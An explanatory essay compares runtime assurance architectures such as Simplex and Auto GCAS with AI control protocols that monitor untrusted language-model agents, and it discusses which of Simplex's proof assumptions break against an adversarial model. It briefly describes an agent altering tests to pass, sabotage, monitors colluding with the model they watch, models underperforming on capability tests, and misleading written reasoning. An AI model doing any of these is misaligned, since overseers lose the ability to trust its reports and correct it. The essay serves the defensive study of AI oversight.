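# Runtime assurance architectures compared with AI control protocols

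## Using a component that cannot be verified

Runtime assurance is a way of building a machine so that an unverified component can safely control it. A monitor watches the machine and overrides the component before the machine violates a stated safety condition. Engineers use runtime assurance in aircraft, cars and robots, and its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. AI control protocols are newer procedures with a similar structure. They are for organisations that want to use a powerful language model but cannot rule out that it will work against them. The protocols use monitoring, editing, auditing and restricted access to limit the harm the model could do.

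The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a training flight over Arizona in May 2016 that illustrates runtime assurance, the older of the two approaches. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity and over 400 knots. The turn became a dive, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out the altitude and then told the student to pull up, but he was unconscious and could not respond. His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed the order to recover three times. At about the third call, the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its average rate of descent,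 it would have hit the ground in a little over three seconds.

Auto GCAS continuously computes the path the jet would fly if the recovery manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a terrain profile drawn from stored elevation data. When the path touches the terrain, allowing for a buffer, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the ground is no longer a threat. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit's Air Force account of the same flight, the student pilot remembered waking to the word "recover", being confused for a second and then starting to pull up, by which time the automatic recovery was already under way. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, which the laboratory helped to develop, with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The system is still in service, and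 the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing work to expand and upgrade it.

Auto GCAS can do far less than the student pilot. On the F-16 it has a single manoeuvre, and it cannot fly a mission or land, while the student can usually do both. Its advantage is that engineers can check one simple manoeuvre thoroughly in advance. The recovery also does not depend on why the jet is diving, because it is triggered by the aircraft's path, which can be the same whether the pilot has fainted or misread the altimeter.

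Runtime assurance and AI control both start from the problem that nobody can verify the behaviour of the component that does the job best. The designer therefore makes safety depend on something simpler instead of trying to verify that component.

### What verification would take

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, whether it is a chemical works, a spacecraft or a car. The plant has a state, such as its position, speed and remaining fuel. A controller reads the state and chooses an input, such as a thrust or a steering angle, which changes the state. A controller can be a few lines of code, a neural network or a person. In the Arizona case, the jet was the plant and the student was the controller.

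Verification means showing that a system meets its requirements. Hobbs and colleagues give the usual summary, "Did we build the system right?", and distinguish it from validation, which checks that the requirements were the right ones. Verification can be very demanding. Commercial aviation requires evidence that no failure is more likely than one in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log that many. For a small, simple controller, mathematical proof and exhaustive analysis can provide much of the evidence that flight testing cannot.

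Engineers mostly can't verify a large neural network. Its behaviour depends on a huge quantity of numbers set by training, and engineers can't tell from those numbers what the network will do. Researchers have proved safety properties for some neural controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that the complexity of these systems often rules out a rigorous guarantee. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view about foundation models, the large general-purpose models, including language models, that developers now build into vehicles and robots. One obstacle is the models' size. Another is that proving a component correct requires a definition of correct behaviour, which is very hard to write for an open-ended model. A high benchmark score is not a substitute for proof, because it measures only the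 model and safety depends on the whole system. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues recommend surrounding the model with parts that engineers can check, so that the model itself doesn't have to be trusted. The bottom layer of their proposed stack is a Simplex architecture.

The parts of a system that can be verified may need to assume very little about the rest. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a paper by Slagel, White and colleagues from NASA's Langley Research Center, proves that a drone following another will keep its distance. The proof treats the follower's main controller as a black box, so it could be a neural network or anything else. The proof relies on a limit on how fast each drone can fly, a known braking rate, and a monitor that checks the gap between the drones often enough.

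Runtime assurance does not depend on knowing how a component works, so it can also be used to run code from strangers. The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that outside researchers use over the internet, runs their control programs on real robots. Checking each program beforehand would take the staff too long. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the laboratory treats every program as a black box and changes its commands only where they would make robots collide.

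The same tutorial advises using a simple controller if one can meet the requirements. Runtime assurance adds cost and hardware that can itself fail, and it gives an attacker more to attack. It is worth using when the task needs a component too complicated to verify and a failure would be serious.

### Simplex and the software upgrade

Simplex began as a way to install new software without stopping the factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that had found a way to improve a plant's yield and quality and had demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The production line never adopted it because doing so meant changing several hundred lines of control code whose author had left the company. The last attempt to modify that code had shut down the process and cost thousands of dollars,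 so the line manager reasonably refused the change.

The standard protection of the time was to run identical copies of a program on several computers and use the majority output. This protects against a broken computer but not against a bug, because every copy has the same bug. It also creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If only a minority of the computers are upgraded, the others outvote them and the improvement has no effect. If a majority are upgraded, a bug in the new version brings down the system.

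They responded by letting the versions differ. Two controllers can give different outputs as long as both meet the requirements that matter, and one can perform much worse than the other. One of their examples is an oxygen mask, which is a poor replacement for a pressurised cabin but keeps the passengers alive. The new, more sophisticated controller therefore runs the plant, while a simple, trusted one stands ready to take over if the plant nears its safety limits. They demonstrated this with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless something keeps correcting it. They invited audiences to rewrite the control software while it ran and to add any bugs they liked. They reported that audiences could improve the balancing but could not make it worse.

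Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a process that semiconductor plants use to deposit thin films. Lui Sha made the general case in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, summarises the idea as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one while gaining the features of the other. By then the emphasis had moved from upgrades to reliability in general. Foo's seminar slides on Sha's article, which share its title, report the argument that a system is made reliable by a simple core that can be relied on for the critical functions, not by variety among its components.

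Because the unverified component can be any software, it can be a neural network. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a survey of AI in communications networks, traces this use of neural networks to the Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues, which pairs a neural controller with a verified one. Regulators have also gained tools for runtime assurance. The standards body ASTM published its first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft in 2017.

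For most of this history, engineers were concerned with errors such as a bug, a bad model of the plant or a pilot who blacks out. Sha and colleagues considered deliberate attack as early as 1995, reporting that a three-computer version of their system could withstand someone with full administrator rights on one of the computers. Attacks became a separate research topic after Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at industrial control systems. In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) write that people had until then considered such systems invulnerable to software attack, and they present a Simplex design meant to improve security. The attacker they consider is still an outsider who breaks in.

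### Agents, misalignment and AI control

AI control starts from the suspicion that the component itself might be the adversary. What language models now do helps explain why.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it can only affect what its readers think. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, to run a program, edit a file or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it.

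*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent of this kind that looks after the electric power systems in a fleet of service vehicles. A generative model acts as planner and proposes explanations, tests and actions. A tool router turns these proposals into permitted operations, such as querying a vehicle's data or scheduling a dispatch, and an execution gateway checks each operation before it runs. A separate supervisor holds the spending limits and the rules for a safe halt. In control engineering terms, the planner is the controller and the plant is whatever the tools can reach. For an office agent, the plant might be a company's code, databases and employee inboxes.

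Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model's behaviour aims at and what its developers or operators want. It can arise because developers do not program a model's aims directly. They train the network until its outputs score well, and outputs can score well for more than one reason. A model that behaves well only when a test seems likely could give the same results on every test the developer runs as a model that pursues the intended goal. Much misalignment is minor, such as when a coding agent alters a test in order to pass it, although its user wanted the bug fixed.

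The worrying case is an adversarial model, meaning one that chooses its actions partly for their chances of getting past the people and software overseeing it. We can call a model adversarial without taking a view on whether it is conscious or malicious. A chess program similarly picks moves because they defeat the opponent's replies, whether or not it has an inner life.

Researchers developed AI control in the 2020s out of concern about that case. Most alignment research tries to produce models with the right aims, while control researchers study what an organisation can safely do with a capable model if that attempt has failed unnoticed. They need to show only that nobody can yet rule out that a given model is misaligned, which is much easier than showing that it is. The typical arrangement places a weaker but more trusted model, or a person, between the capable model's proposals and their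 effects.

### Whether the guarantee survives an adversary

That is close enough to Simplex that people working on language models have begun to cite it as a precedent, without claiming its formal guarantees. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice that language models give in industrial settings, adopts the separation between a capable untrusted component and an independent check, but states that it does not inherit those guarantees. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a gate for AI agents' changes to cloud infrastructure, similarly distinguishes its gate from runtime shields. Shields usually enforce formal limits on a system's state, while the gate's judgement of whether a change makes sense is probabilistic.

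Read literally, the runtime assurance guarantee already covers an adversarial controller. Hobbs and colleagues define an assured mechanism as one that keeps the whole system safe for all time, whichever primary controller the designer picks, and that includes a hostile one. If no step in the proof depends on what the controller is trying to do, the controller's hostility should not affect the proof.

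But the proof also assumes that the monitor has an accurate picture of the state, that the controller can affect the plant only through the monitor, and that the fallback works from wherever it takes over. A fainting pilot or a buggy upgrade may violate one of these assumptions by accident, but an adversarial controller could look for the one that is easiest to violate. Auto GCAS lets the pilot interrupt a recovery or switch the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped to win pilots' trust. Those options make sense for a pilot who wants to get home, but not for a controller that might be trying to crash. The question is which assumptions behind runtime assurance still hold when the monitored component may be an adversary, and what, if anything, can replace the ones that don't.

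## The Simplex design and its safety guarantee

Simplex guarantees that a plant that starts in a suitable state never enters a forbidden one, whatever commands the untrusted component sends. The proof takes only a few lines. Most of the work is calculating which states are suitable, and the guarantee depends on the assumptions behind that calculation.

### Failure, recovery and invariance

The designer begins with the failure set, which is the set of states the system must never enter. For a car driving towards a wall, these are the states in which the car has reached the wall. For two aircraft in formation, they might be the states in which the aircraft are less than 30 metres apart.

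A monitor that waits until the system is about to enter the failure set will often act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't be stopped in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the system within a smaller set of states, called the recoverable set, from which the fallback can keep it out of the failure set forever.

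Which states are recoverable depends on the fallback. A car that brakes hard can recover from states in which a car that brakes gently would hit the wall. Control engineers call the set of all states from which some controller could keep the plant safe, given its physical limits, the viability kernel. In the car example, a fallback that brakes as hard as possible can recover from every state in the viability kernel. A cruder fallback recovers from fewer states, so the untrusted component can be allowed to operate in fewer states.

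A set is forward invariant under a controller if a system that starts in the set and runs under that controller never leaves it. The recoverable set is forward invariant under the fallback. If the fallback could take the system from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one, the system could go on to reach the failure set, so the original state would not have been recoverable. This argument relies on the words "for ever" in the definition. If a fallback could keep an aircraft safe for only ten seconds, then after one second it would have nine seconds left, and the aircraft would no longer be in the set of states that are safe for ten.

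### The switching condition and the proof

The monitor checks the system at regular intervals. It allows the untrusted command only if every state the system could reach before the next check is recoverable. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

The number of states the monitor has to consider depends on the information available to it. In the basic algorithm that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor receives the proposed command, predicts the next state under it, and tests whether that state is in the protected set. This is enough if the plant holds the same command until the next check. If the command could change in the meantime, the monitor has to account for everything the motors and brakes can do. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) takes this stricter approach for groups of robots. Each robot's monitor calculates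 how much safety margin the worst permitted commands could use up in one period, and switches to the fallback if the remaining margin is smaller than that.

The safety proof is by induction over the checks. Assume that the system is in a recoverable state at the first check, and suppose that it is in one at some later check. If the monitor allows the untrusted command, every state the system can reach before the next check is recoverable, because that is the condition for allowing it. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback runs, and forward invariance keeps the system in the recoverable set. In both cases the system is still recoverable at the next check. Since no recoverable state belongs to the failure set, the system never fails.

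In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA use a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to verify a version of this argument. They prove a general rule that the whole system is safe if the designer can show three things about its parts. First, the system starts safe. Second, the untrusted controller cannot break the safety requirement between checks, and it leaves the system in a state that meets a stated handover condition whenever the monitor calls for a switch. Third, the fallback keeps the system safe from any state that meets that condition. Their example is a vehicle approaching a wall, and the proof assumes nothing about the untrusted controller except a limit on its acceleration. They report that working through the proof showed them how often the monitor had to check.

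### A car approaching a wall

A similar example with numbers shows why the interval between checks matters. A car is heading toward a wall at 20 m/s, and it can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s². Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, or 400/16 = 25 m. If the monitor could check continuously and brake instantly, it could leave the untrusted controller in charge until the car was 25 m from the wall.

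Now suppose that the monitor checks every 0.1 s. Just after a check, the untrusted controller might accelerate as hard as it can. By the next check the car would have covered about 2.0 m and reached 20.3 m/s, and from that speed it needs about 25.8 m to stop. The monitor must therefore switch at about 27.8 m. In general, for a speed v, a maximum acceleration a, a braking rate b and an interval T, the untrusted controller may continue only while the distance to the wall is greater than

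vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b.

If the monitor checks only once a second, the car could travel 21.5 m between checks and reach 23 m/s, at which point it would need another 33.1 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch at about 54.6 m, more than twice the car's stopping distance at its initial speed.

If the monitor has access to the command and the car is guaranteed to hold it until the next check, the monitor can intervene slightly later. It could let the car coast at any distance over 27 m with checks every 0.1 s, or over 45 m with checks every second.

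The figure of 27.8 m is calculated for a controller that accelerates toward the wall as hard as the engine allows. The calculation doesn't depend on the reason for the command, so it applies equally to a driver who has confused the pedals, a program with a sign error and a program written to destroy the car. A more cunning hostile controller can't do any more harm, because no permitted command is worse than full acceleration. The proof therefore covers every permitted command, but a well-behaved controller also has to give up the last 2.8 m of road.

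### Computing the recoverable set

For the car, the recoverable set comes from one line of algebra. Most plants have no such formula, so engineers approximate the set. The approximation must err on the small side, because including an unrecoverable state would invalidate the safety proof. Leaving out recoverable states makes the monitor switch earlier than it needs to, which reduces performance.

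The oldest method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and always falls while the fallback is running. If the value starts below some level, it stays below that level, so the states below it form a forward invariant set. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a weight on a damped spring, whose position x and velocity y must both stay between −1 and 1. Their function is 1.2x² + 0.2xy + 1.1y². Under the fallback it changes at a rate of −0.2x² − 2y², which is negative everywhere except at rest. The states where the function is at most 1 form an ellipse that fits inside the permitted square. At run time the monitor only has to evaluate the function and compare the result with 1. The ellipse covers only about two thirds of the square, and some states outside it are also recoverable. For systems whose equations are polynomials, a computer can search for a suitable function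 using sum-of-squares optimisation, which takes a moderate to large amount of computation.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can follow the true boundary of the recoverable set, whatever its shape. It treats safety as a game between a controller trying to keep the system out of the failure set and a disturbance trying to push it in. For each state, a solver computes how close the system will come to failure if both sides play optimally. A state is recoverable if the controller can always keep the system some distance from failure, and the controller's optimal moves provide a fallback.

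The drawback is that memory use grows exponentially with the number of state variables, because standard solvers store the answer on a grid that covers every combination of their values. With 100 points for each variable, the car's position and speed need 10,000 grid points, and a system with six variables needs a trillion. A realistic F-16 model with 16 variables would need 10³², which no computer could store.

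A control barrier function limits how fast the system may use up its safety margin. For the car, the margin could be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. One possible rule is that the margin may not shrink faster, in metres per second, than its current size in metres. At 20 m/s, the car may accelerate fully when it is 52.5 m from the wall. At 45 m it may coast but not accelerate, at 35 m it must brake at 4 m/s² or more, and at 25 m it must brake as hard as it can. The monitor can therefore adjust the untrusted command gradually. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem to find the acceptable command closest to the one proposed. It is hard to define the margin so that the motors and brakes can always carry out at least one acceptable command.

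The 2020 paper by Mehmood and colleagues builds a barrier function for robots from their braking distances and divides responsibility for avoiding each collision equally between the two robots. They tested it in simulation on 15 robots that followed a well-known set of flocking rules. Under the rules alone, robots came too close to one another several times before the flock settled after about 40 seconds. With a monitor and a fallback on each robot, none came too close, and the flock settled after about 18 seconds. The fallbacks were in control 2.47% of the time on average.

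Engineers can also avoid computing the whole set in advance. In online reachability, the monitor simulates the fallback from the state that the untrusted command would lead to. Auto GCAS works in roughly this way. A simulation of limited length can't show that the system will stay safe for ever, so it has to end in a small set already known to be invariant. A car could end at rest, an aeroplane in a holding circle, and a spacecraft in an orbit that stays clear of its neighbour.

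If wind or sensor noise makes the outcome uncertain, the monitor must compute a set of possible states instead of a single path. Exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so the software encloses them in simpler shapes such as boxes. Each enclosure includes some states the system could never reach, and the excess can build up from one step to the next. A long look-ahead can therefore make the monitor intervene unnecessarily.

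### Black-Box Simplex

Classic Simplex requires a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that a standard optimisation method can produce one when the plant's equations and limits are linear, but that nonlinear plants have no such direct method. Their design drops the requirement. Neither the main controller nor the fallback needs advance verification, because the monitor checks each escape plan before the system relies on it. At every step:

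1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback, which can be a neural network or any other planner, produces a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one and then tries to bring the system to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence. If the system would stay safe for ever, the monitor stores the sequence in place of the old one. If not, it keeps the old one.
4. The monitor sends the first command of the stored sequence to the plant and keeps the rest for the next step.

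An untrusted command therefore reaches the plant only if it comes with an escape plan that has passed the check. The proof is again by induction. The system starts with a safe sequence, the monitor replaces it only with another safe sequence, and what remains of a safe sequence after its first command is still safe. If the planner crashes or the simulation takes too long, the monitor continues with the stored sequence. A filter based on a barrier function has no stored sequence to fall back on, and Mehmood and colleagues point out that it can become unsafe if its optimisation problem has no solution.

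This proof also holds for a monitor that rejects every new sequence, in which case the untrusted controller's commands would never be executed. The paper therefore includes a second theorem, on transparency. The untrusted controller stays in control throughout if it proposes only recoverable commands, the planner finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

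In the first case study, simulated robots start around a circle and each tries to reach the opposite side. Mehmood and colleagues deliberately weakened the controllers by cutting their calculations short. In a run with seven robots, the planner eventually produced paths that crossed. The monitor rejected them, and the stored sequence brought all seven robots out safely. In a run with 12 robots, the monitor fell back on stored commands ten times. Every robot still reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units; the required minimum was 1.7.

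The second case study uses simulated F-16s that fly towards the centre of a circle from all sides. The fallback is a set of neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The researchers had good reasons to distrust these networks. The networks are a compressed approximation of a much larger table of advice, their designers had mainly considered encounters between two aircraft, and the advice assumes that an aircraft can start turning at once, whereas an F-16 has to roll first. The researchers compared the networks on their own with the same networks inside Black-Box Simplex, which they usually set to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

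| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but kept the aircraft much further apart than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer to their direct routes. With 15, the aircraft circled the centre as if at a roundabout, which nobody had programmed them to do. In a run with seven aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 277 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex prevented collisions in that run with required separations of 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet. Changing the requirement meant changing one number in the monitor, while the original system would have needed new tables and retrained networks.

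These results show that the monitor's logic works even when both controllers make mistakes. They are weaker evidence about real aircraft, because the monitor made its predictions with the same equations that moved the simulated jets. A result only half a foot above the limit leaves almost no margin for errors in the model, although the official threshold for a near mid-air collision is much lower, at 500 feet. The simulation may also be too slow. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, but that falls to less than four times for 15 aircraft simulated one after another. In the two seconds between decisions, the monitor could then predict only about seven seconds ahead. A practical version would need more processors or a faster simulation.

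### Handing control back

After the fallback takes over, the monitor can return control to the untrusted component at any check where the switching condition holds, and the induction proof still applies. But returning control at the first such check can make the system switch repeatedly between the two controllers, which wears out machinery and makes the ride unpleasant for passengers.

The car shows how this can happen. While it brakes at its full 8 m/s², its distance to the wall and its stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so its margin stays at about 2.8 m. But as the car slows, the untrusted controller can use up less margin in one interval. After a tenth of a second of braking, 2.8 m is enough to pass the test, and the untrusted controller could regain control and accelerate again.

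Designers therefore usually make the test for handing back control stricter than the test for taking it. Mehmood and colleagues' design for groups of robots hands back control only when the margin is several times what the worst commands could use up in one step. If the car's monitor required ten times that amount, it would keep braking until the car had slowed to below 2 m/s. Other systems, including Auto GCAS, keep control until a separate condition is met, and some wait for a person to reset them.

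### Less cautious regions

An unnecessarily small protected set makes the fallback take over too often, and researchers are still looking for ways to enlarge it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its planned path on a pavement. A controller trained by trial and error steers the robot, and the fallback is a simple geometric rule that steers towards a point further along the path. The monitor predicts the robot's state one control period ahead and allows the command if the fallback could return the robot to the path from there without breaking the one-metre limit. After a switch, the fallback keeps control for a minimum period so that the robot can settle.

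*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, makes this design less conservative. A single protected set has to work on every bend the robot might meet, so it leaves out states that would be safe on a left-hand bend but dangerous on a right-hand one. The paper's method instead calculates a separate set for each narrow range of curvature. It divides the possible states into small cells and keeps a cell only if the fallback would bring the robot back from every state in it without breaking the limit. The calculation took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback, but it happens before the robot sets off. While the robot is moving, the monitor combines only the sets for the bends that the robot could meet during a recovery.

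The robot also has two fallbacks. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers sooner. The monitor allows an untrusted command if either fallback could recover from the resulting state. It returns control to the untrusted controller when the robot enters a central ellipse in which the fallback is known to be stable, so the monitor doesn't need to enforce a minimum period of fallback control.

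In 4,000 simulated runs, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds, and the robot never strayed more than a metre from its path. With both fallbacks available, the monitor could wait to intervene until the robot was 0.44 m off the path on average, compared with 0.39 m or 0.41 m with only one.

The simulated robot moved according to the same equations that the researchers had used to calculate the sets. In a more realistic simulator, with wheel slip and sensor noise, predicting one period ahead was no longer enough, and the robot strayed by up to 3.3 m. On the real robot, the largest deviations with one-period prediction ranged from 5.4 m to 11.4 m. The robot did not stay within a metre in every test until the monitor assumed that the untrusted command would continue for 15 periods, or three quarters of a second. It then never strayed by more than 0.7 m.

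The proof was correct, but it assumed that the robot's wheels never slipped. The longer prediction is a safety margin that Jäger and colleagues found by experiment. They say that including wheel slip and motor delays in the original calculation could provide a proven margin instead.

### What the proof assumes

A Simplex proof depends on five assumptions about the real world, one of which is that the equations are valid. The car example, with checks every 0.1 s, shows how much each assumption matters.

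- **The monitor knows the state.** If the speedometer reads 20 m/s when the car is really doing 21, the monitor could switch too late, and the car would hit the wall at about 6.5 m/s. The effect is the same whether the sensor is faulty or someone has tampered with it. If engineers know how large the error can be, the monitor can allow for it by treating the state as a region instead of a point. In the seven-robot case study, Mehmood and colleagues calculated the future states with sensor noise included in about 1.5 milliseconds.
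- **The model is valid.** On a wet road where the brakes manage only 5 m/s² instead of 8, the car could still be doing more than 12 m/s when it reached the wall. The monitor can allow for disturbances too, provided that engineers have set a correct limit on their size.
- **The inputs are bounded.** The untrusted controller can send only commands within the stated range, and only through the monitor. If the engine could accelerate the car at 6 m/s² instead of 3, the monitor would have to switch at 28.6 m, so switching at 27.8 m could be too late.
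- **The monitor is on time.** If it misses a single check, the car has twice as long to accelerate, and the safe switching distance rises to 30.6 m. In the delivery robot, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and 4.13 at worst, out of the 50 available. Jäger and colleagues note that the gap between these two figures needs more study, because the guarantee depends on the slowest decision.
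- **The fallback works.** It has to work from every state in the recoverable set, for as long as the system needs it. Black-Box Simplex doesn't need a fallback that always finds a good plan, but it does need the plant to carry out the stored commands as predicted. In some conditions a system has no usable fallback at all. According to the requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list for Auto GCAS, it must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. In those conditions, avoiding the ground is up to the pilot.

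## AI control protocols and how their parts correspond to Simplex

A control protocol gives most of the work to a model that its operators don't trust, and uses a small amount of more trusted labour to check that work. Suppose a company asks an untrusted language model agent to repair its billing software. The agent reads the code and proposes changes. A weaker model that the company trusts more reviews each change before it takes effect. If a change looks suspicious, the protocol edits it or replaces it with something safer, such as the trusted model's own simpler repair. An engineer also audits a limited number of cases in detail.

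The company could give the whole job to the trusted model, which would do it badly. Engineers could review every change, but they would lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two further limits of human review: some decisions come too fast for people, and people tend to trust automated systems more than they should.

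### The untrusted insider

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's two lines of defence against misalignment, alignment training and control. Control treats the model as an untrusted insider, much as a security department would treat an employee who might be working for a rival. The department would restrict the employee's access, keep logs and look for unusual behaviour. Shah and colleagues think that operators can restrict a model more tightly than a person because its job is usually narrower. A coding agent might manage with read-only access to the internet and permission to write to a few approved sites, which would be unworkable for a human programmer.

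Thoroughly reviewing everything an agent does would take too many resources, so Shah and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which a lightweight monitor checks everything and passes doubtful cases to more resource-intensive monitors. The operator can respond to a flag by replacing the action, auditing the case or shutting the model down. Because shutdown is so disruptive, Shah and colleagues would usually prefer an audit first, even when the monitor's confidence is extremely high.

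Developers now use some of these methods on agents inside their own companies. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes Google's plan for trusted AI "supervisors" that review an agent's reasoning, plans and actions and can block harmful actions. A prototype has reviewed a million coding tasks after the fact. Most of the events it flagged came from agents that had misunderstood a request or been too eager to fulfil it, with no sign of adversarial intent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a long task throughout. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue.

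Bengio and colleagues called AI control a nascent field in February 2026, and these accounts don't show that it has matured. The accounts come from the developers themselves, and Google's finding about flagged events doesn't show what the monitor missed.

### Matching the parts

Most parts of a control protocol have a counterpart in Simplex, but none of the matches is exact.

| Simplex | Control protocol | Where the match fails |
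|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | Untrusted model | Engineers know the range of a controller's commands and can calculate the worst one. Nobody can do the same for an agent's tool calls in general. |
| Monitor with a proven switching condition | Trusted model or person who reviews the work | The reviewer makes a judgement, which can be wrong. |
| Verified fallback | Edited or replacement output, a pause, or a more trusted model | Operators usually have no proof that the substitute is safe in the situation at hand. |
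| Failure set | Harm policy | The policy is in words, and a person or model has to interpret them. |
| Recoverable set | No ready counterpart | A harm policy forbids certain outcomes but doesn't identify the situations from which the fallback could still prevent them. |
| Return of control after a recovery | Permission to continue after a review | Simplex looks only at the state of the plant. In control, a flag is also evidence about the model. |
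| No counterpart | Audit after the fact | The Simplex guarantee has already failed once the plant enters the failure set. |

The match can be closer if the task has well-understood mathematics. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating mission-critical engineering and operations, uses learned agents as the untrusted controller and a validated solver or collision-avoidance algorithm as the verified one, with a rules engine deciding between them. Even then, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out, engineers must design the switching rule separately for each system. That is manageable for a car, which does the same job every day, but an office agent's rule might have to cover both editing a spreadsheet and writing to a supplier.

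A harm policy can mix rules that software can check with rules that need judgement. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. Ordinary software can enforce a daily limit on transfers by adding up the amounts. Another rule forbids the assistant to email personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Software can check the list, but only a fallible judge can decide whether the message contains personal information. The transfer limit therefore works much like a failure set, but enforcement of the email rule is only as reliable as the judge.

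Control monitors also use evidence about an agent's purpose, which Simplex ignores. Auto GCAS, for example, takes no account of why a jet is diving. Google's supervisors read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and OpenAI's monitor looks for signs that a series of steps is getting around a user's restrictions. This can help because the same action can have a harmless or harmful purpose, such as deleting old files to tidy up or to destroy records. But the written reasoning comes from the component under suspicion, and Bengio and colleagues warn that it can become misleading if developers train the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless.

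Evidence about purpose also affects what should happen after an intervention. The car's monitor can safely return control even to a controller that has just steered at the wall a hundred times, because the monitor will stop it the next time too. But if a company catches its agent deliberately sabotaging the billing software, the agent's other work becomes suspect, so the company would have good reason to stop using the agent for important work and to recheck changes that the monitor had already approved.

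Auditing after the fact works only because some harms are slow or reversible. Engineers who use Simplex may study logs after an incident, but the proof doesn't depend on it, and studying logs can't undo a collision with the wall. By contrast, a bad change to billing software might sit unused for a day, and an auditor who finds it in time can remove it. Shah and Flynn therefore allow delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions, but want the monitor to block particularly dangerous ones before they happen. Audits can also show that a model is misaligned before it does something worse.

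The time available for a response varies just as widely. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process if its staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert was false. Stopping is the default, as it is in many Simplex systems, but the car's monitor has only a tenth of a second between checks. If the flagged process keeps running while staff investigate, halting it after 30 minutes may prevent a harm that takes a day, but it is too late to stop an email from being sent.

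### Two meanings of "trusted"

In Simplex, a trusted component is one that engineers have verified against a specification. In AI control, a trusted model is one that its operators judge unlikely to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Nobody has verified the model against a specification, and doing so would be hard because it is usually a neural network.

Operators often trust a model because it is weak. Shah and colleagues are concerned about collusion, in which a misaligned monitor deliberately fails to report the untrusted model's bad behaviour. The simplest precaution is to choose a monitor that isn't capable of colluding. To collude, a model would need to understand its own situation and reason strategically, and developers can test for both abilities. But a misaligned model might have a reason to do badly on these tests, so a low score doesn't prove that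 it can't collude.

Another option is to use the previous generation of model as the monitor, on the grounds that its developers have already aligned it. This requires alignment training to have worked at least once. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, it is therefore a poor basis for a second line of defence, which is supposed to work when that training fails.

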